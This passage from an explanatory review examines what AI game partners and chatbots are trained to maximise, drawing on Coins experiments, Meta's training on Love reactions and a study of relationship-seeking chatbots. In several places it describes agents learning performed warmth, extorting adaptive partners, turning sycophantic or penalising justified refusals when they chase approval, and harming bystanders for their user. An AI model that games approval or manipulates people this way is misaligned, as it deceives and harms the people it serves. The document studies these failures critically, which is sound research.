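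Human feedback is slow to collect, which creates another risk. At the pace people played, the Coins agents' 50 million training steps would take nearly 2,800 hours. Developers would probably train mostly against simulated people instead, as El and Zou did and as Williams and colleagues did. An agent could then learn signs of warmth that work only on the simulated people, or that exploit errors in how the simulation represents what people want.

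Researchers could measure how much of an agent's warmth is performed. They would train the agent to be chosen, then have people play with it both in games that affect whether they choose it again and in games that do not. The agent's observations would indicate which kind of game it was playing. An agent with a fixed concern for the other player should leave the same coins alone in both. If participants earned fewer points in the games that did not affect their choice, the difference would show how much of the agent's consideration was aimed at being chosen.

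## What should an agent meant for human partners be trained to maximise?

The most defensible training objective is a weighted sum of the outcomes of everyone the agent affects. In the game Coins, people preferred agents trained on such a sum to selfish ones, and the sum can include people who have no say in which agent is chosen. People's choices among agents are better used to test the trained agent than to train it, though the case for this is less settled and rests mostly on evidence from chatbots.

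The table compares six candidates. People have played Coins only with agents from the first two rows. The other predictions follow from the payoffs and from how each kind of training works.

| Objective | Best case | Behaviour in Coins | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own score | Both players share one score, as in Overcooked | Takes the nearest coin of either colour | Gains at the person's expense |
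| A fixed weighted sum of both scores | The designer knows both players' rewards | At 45°, leaves the person's coins alone | Needs the person's reward, and keeps giving to people who exploit it |
| The person's score alone | The person wants a helper | Stands idle under the original payoffs; collects its own leftover coins under the shifted ones | Has no limit on what it gives up, or on what it does to others for the person |
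| Conditional cooperation | The same partners meet often, and some would exploit a generous agent | Leaves coins alone until the person takes too many of its own, then retaliates for a while | May seem hostile to someone who misses the reason |
| A learned model of human ratings | People recognise good treatment that nobody can write down as a rule | Shows restraint wherever the model predicts a better rating for it | Learns gestures that raise ratings without helping |
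| The person's decision to return | People know what they are getting and have good alternatives | Shows restraint while a choice lies ahead, and takes everything in the last game | People return to things that do not benefit them |

### Helpers and retaliators

Under the shifted payoffs, an agent rewarded only for the person's points could earn the person more than any other partner in the table. Suppose a person playing alone collects 12 of the 18 coins that appear and earns 36 points. About three of the six missed coins are the agent's colour, and the person gets 2 points for each of these the agent collects. An agent that collects only those three coins raises the person's score to 42. By the earlier estimate, the person earns 35 with a considerate agent that splits 14 coins evenly with them.

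Such an agent can always stand still, so if it has trained well, the person should never earn less with it than alone. None of the other objectives guarantees this. But in self-play, its copy would never take its coins, so the agent would learn to collect all of them, including those a person would have taken for 3 points. To learn to hold back, it would need practice with partners who play more like people.

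Conditional cooperation also depends on the training partners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a mixture of simple strategies and other learners. These agents learned to work out during a game what kind of partner they had and ended up cooperating. Agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting against each other.

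When one agent simply played the best response to whatever its partner did, another agent learned to extort it, taking a larger share of the reward by exploiting the way it adapted. No people took part, but people also adapt to their partners, so an agent trained to maximise its own score against realistic simulated people might learn to extort them.

### What two angles can show

The Coins results support choosing 45° over 0° in that game. Two angles are too few to show how preference changes as concern for the other player increases, or to identify a best angle.

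The payoffs suggest what a study with more angles should look for. Suppose one player will collect a coin if the other leaves it. If the coin is the agent's colour, taking it is worth cos θ to the agent under the original payoffs, and letting the person take it is worth sin θ − 2 cos θ. These are equal when tan θ = 3, at about 71.6°. The shifted payoffs give the same boundary. Together with the 18.4° boundary for the person's coins, this predicts three styles of play:

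- Below 18.4°, the agent takes coins of both colours.
- Between 18.4° and 71.6°, it takes its own coins and leaves the person's.
- Above 71.6°, it also leaves its own coins for a person who wants them.

Nobody has asked people to play with an agent that gives way on its own coins. One participant found a 45° agent "almost too cautious in going after coins", so a more generous agent might not be a more attractive partner.

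Results from a game with a shared goal suggest that what an agent should maximise depends on how many targets are available. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had 287 people intercept moving targets together with agents that followed written rules. One agent avoided whatever target the person was pursuing and went for the least valuable of the others. When targets were scarce, people chose this agent in 67 per cent of comparisons, more often than any other. When targets were plentiful, they chose it in 44 per cent and rated it the least competent, because leaving the best targets to the person no longer helped much and chasing the worst ones looked foolish.

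Experiments without people have tested a wider range of angles. In the mixed populations that McKee and colleagues trained in 2020, the combined return in HarvestPatch rose gradually with the average angle, while in Cleanup it stayed near zero up to 45° and then climbed steeply. How return changes with the angle therefore depends on the game, even without considering people's preferences.

The closest thing to a dose-response curve with people comes from research on chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" (joking, claiming feelings and showing personal interest in the user). They tested five strengths, from strongly avoiding a relationship to strongly seeking one. People found the moderately relationship-seeking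 version the most appealing, and the strongest version put them off. The study varied conversational style, which has no equivalent angle in Coins, but the result is a reason not to assume that people's liking keeps rising with warmth.

### When the agent cannot see the person's reward

The designers of Coins wrote the payoffs, so they could add the other player's points to an agent's reward. Outside games, people don't have points, such as a score for how well a ride in a self-driving car is going for the passenger. Designers therefore need another measure of how well the person is doing to use in the weighted sum.

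One option is for the agent to judge the other player's situation by its own experience. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, had each agent learn a model *f* that predicts its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what it observes next. The agent then applies the same model to another player:

estimated reward of the other = *f*(other's observation, other's action, other's next observation).

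In Coins, an agent that has learned it gets 1 point for a coin of its own colour would assume that the other player also gets 1 point for a coin of their colour. This estimate of the other player's reward then goes into an ordinary formula for social preferences, such as the weighted sum.

Mohamed and colleagues tested this in three social dilemmas without people. Agents learned to cooperate in all three, although agents that saw the true rewards produced more in a game about leaving apples to regrow. In a version of Cleanup with five players, the most productive agents saw the true rewards and cared about the others' average outcome. Each group collected about 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Agents that estimated each other's rewards and disliked inequality collected about 12 per cent less and shared both the apples and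 the cleaning almost equally. (These agents also estimated what each player stood to gain later, which may explain more of the difference than the hidden rewards do.)

The method assumes that others value what the agent values. When two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, no group gave them more apples, not even groups that could see the true rewards. The problem would be worse with a person, because the agent's model would account correctly for coins but leave out boredom, guilt and the pleasure of winning, which have no equivalent in the agent's own reward.

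Another option is to infer the reward from behaviour. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats the reward as unknown and looks for one that would explain what people do. This usually assumes that people choose the best actions for their goals, but in a one-minute game, a person who leaves the agent's coins alone might care about fairness or might not have noticed them. The paper also discusses agents that stay uncertain about their true reward. This gives them a reason to check with people before acting, which is easier for an assistant than for a player with a fifth of a second per move.

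### Training on people's reactions

The remaining option is to train agents on human preferences, either by asking people which partners they prefer or by observing which ones they choose again. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a game partner on the preferences of the people who play with it. Siu and colleagues came closest to planning this. They wanted measures that a computer could calculate without people and that could replace human preference as a training reward.

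In Hanabi, Siu and colleagues found no measure that correlated with people's ratings of teamwork at much more than 0.33, when they left out the agent that moved at random. An agent's scores with partners trained by the same method correlated at 0.23, and its scores with unrelated AI partners hardly correlated at all. They suggest blending several measures. They doubt that anyone will find a general-purpose reward for good teammates, since they found no strong one even in a game as restricted as Hanabi.

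Chatbot developers have gone further, because they can learn from millions of users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a chatbot on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to replies. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

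They compared three versions of the chatbot with real users:

| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Effect on the other objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly less helpful, less safe |
| 0.3 | +28% | Clearly less helpful, less safe |

(Helpfulness and safety had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and other models scored them.)

According to the paper's abstract, training maintained helpfulness and safety, but the results show that both declined. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, and when the researchers optimised too strongly for reactions, it began to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal.

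Han and colleagues recommend balancing optimisation for approval against other goals. They warn that using the model of Love reactions alone would mostly reward a positive tone. They chose these reactions partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the following week. That is only a correlation, since people who already like a chatbot will both send Love reactions and come back. Training directly on whether people return would avoid using reactions as a stand-in, but the researchers caution that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from individual replies.

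### Should preference be the target?

The first reason to train agents on people's choices is respect for the person. McKee and colleagues connect the freedom to leave an agent with autonomy, and they treat the choice to play again as a small version of the choice to adopt a technology. An agent can't benefit people who won't use it, whatever its other strengths. Preferences are also available where nobody can define a score. The alternative is often to rely on experts, who may not share users' priorities. Han and colleagues make this point about the annotators who usually rate chatbot replies.

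Gabriel and Ghazavi object that preferences can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists three problems with training an agent on the preferences that people's behaviour reveals: people sometimes want things that harm them, sometimes want to harm others, and adapt their wishes to what they think they can get. In Coins, for example, someone who has met only selfish agents might be content with an agent that takes half of their coins.

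"Preference" can also mean several things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the preferences that a training method elicits from preferences about one's own welfare and from judgements about what is best overall. In the third Coins experiment, participants expressed a preference by clicking one of two options. A participant could click "play again" because the agent was easy to exploit, while knowing that another minute of play would be neither good for them nor fair.

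The study by Kirk and colleagues shows that people can like an AI more without benefiting more from it. In its main experiment, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and their emotional and social health was no better.

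About 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that relationship-seeking chatbots produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them. This is a problem for the last two objectives in the table. Ratings from a first meeting would overstate how much people enjoy the agent later, and people might choose to return because they want the agent more, even though they enjoy it less.

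Because the sessions followed a schedule, the researchers measured wanting mainly through what people reported rather than whether they came back. The relationship-seeking versions also did no measurable harm to health, so the study shows only that people were drawn to something that did not benefit them. The flattery experiments in the previous section come closer to showing that people preferred something harmful.

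Whether to train an agent on people's choices depends on how well they can judge what the agent does for them, and on whether it changes what they want. In Coins with a running score, people could judge this quite well, and a minute's play is unlikely to change what they want, so training on their choices would be fairly safe. It is riskier with a companion that someone talks to every day, because the benefits are hard to see and the agent can influence the preferences that determine its reward.

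### People outside the partnership

Even a fully informed choice reflects only the chooser's interests. In a version of Coins with a bystander, for example, an agent could collect coins for the person who chose it. Each coin would earn that person 1 point, and the bystander would lose 2 points if the coin was theirs. An agent trained to maximise the person's score, ratings or likelihood of returning would take the bystander's coins, and the person would be keener to play with it again the more it took.

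A weighted sum can prevent this. The SVO formula uses the average reward of all the other players. Taking a bystander's coin changes that average by (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, so an agent with any positive angle loses by taking it. This works only if the designer includes the bystander in the average. If the average covers only the person, taking the coin raises it by 1, and the agent takes the coin.

Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that alignment research has mostly considered one person with one AI system. They argue that AI systems should follow principles that the people affected would widely endorse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses a simpler limit based on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may use AI as they wish unless they harm others with it.

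The harm principle is easy to apply to a coin that belongs to someone, but harder to apply to the last seat on a train, which an assistant can get for its user only by leaving someone else without one. A weighted sum can handle such cases, but somebody has to set the weights. Giving everyone's expressed preferences equal weight does not avoid the problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that the total need not match what is good for people overall, and it would usually leave out people who never use the system.

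### Choice as a test

People's choices can still reveal faults in an agent trained to maximise something else. The designer might have chosen a bad angle for the weighted sum, forgotten that people dislike waiting, or overlooked something else that makes the agent unpleasant. If people keep refusing an agent that is supposed to benefit them, the designer has a reason to re-examine its design.

Meta's chatbot provides some evidence that preference works well in this role. Han and colleagues used their model of Love reactions to score ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly on those reactions. The scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in real users' reactions. The researchers propose using the model to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The test would be less informative for a chatbot that had been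 trained on users' approval, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o had.

A test in Coins could combine several of these ideas. Developers would train agents on joint outcomes at about seven angles between 0° and 90°, which would cover all three predicted styles of play. People would then play over several weeks, with a running total on the screen and their pay tied to it. Before each session, they would choose to play with the same agent as last time, with a different agent or alone, and these choices would not be used to train the agents.

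The researchers would compare people's ratings and choices with how much each agent helped them, measured as the points they earned with it minus the points they earned alone. People might rate an agent as warm and keep returning to it without earning more, perhaps because it was good company or because its warmth was performed. If they avoided an agent that helped them earn more, they might have missed the benefit or disliked how the agent treated them. Adding a bystander to some games would show whether an agent became popular by harming someone else.

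Showing people the score would not make them choose by it. In the target game, Mayer and colleagues displayed the person's, agent's and team's scores throughout. People still chose agents whose scores were close to their own and, when targets were scarce, agents that did not steal their targets. Neither the person's own score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect. Ratings predicted more than 80 per cent of choices, while measures of play such as scores and steals predicted 62 per cent. This suggests that impressions predicted choices so well in Coins for reasons beyond the score being hidden. But everyone in the target game received $5 however they played, so they lost no money by ignoring the score.

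A held-out test also becomes less informative with repeated use. If developers keep adjusting an agent until people choose it, they are selecting for popularity much as training would, but more slowly. They would need to decide in advance what counts as passing and reserve one group of participants for testing the final version.
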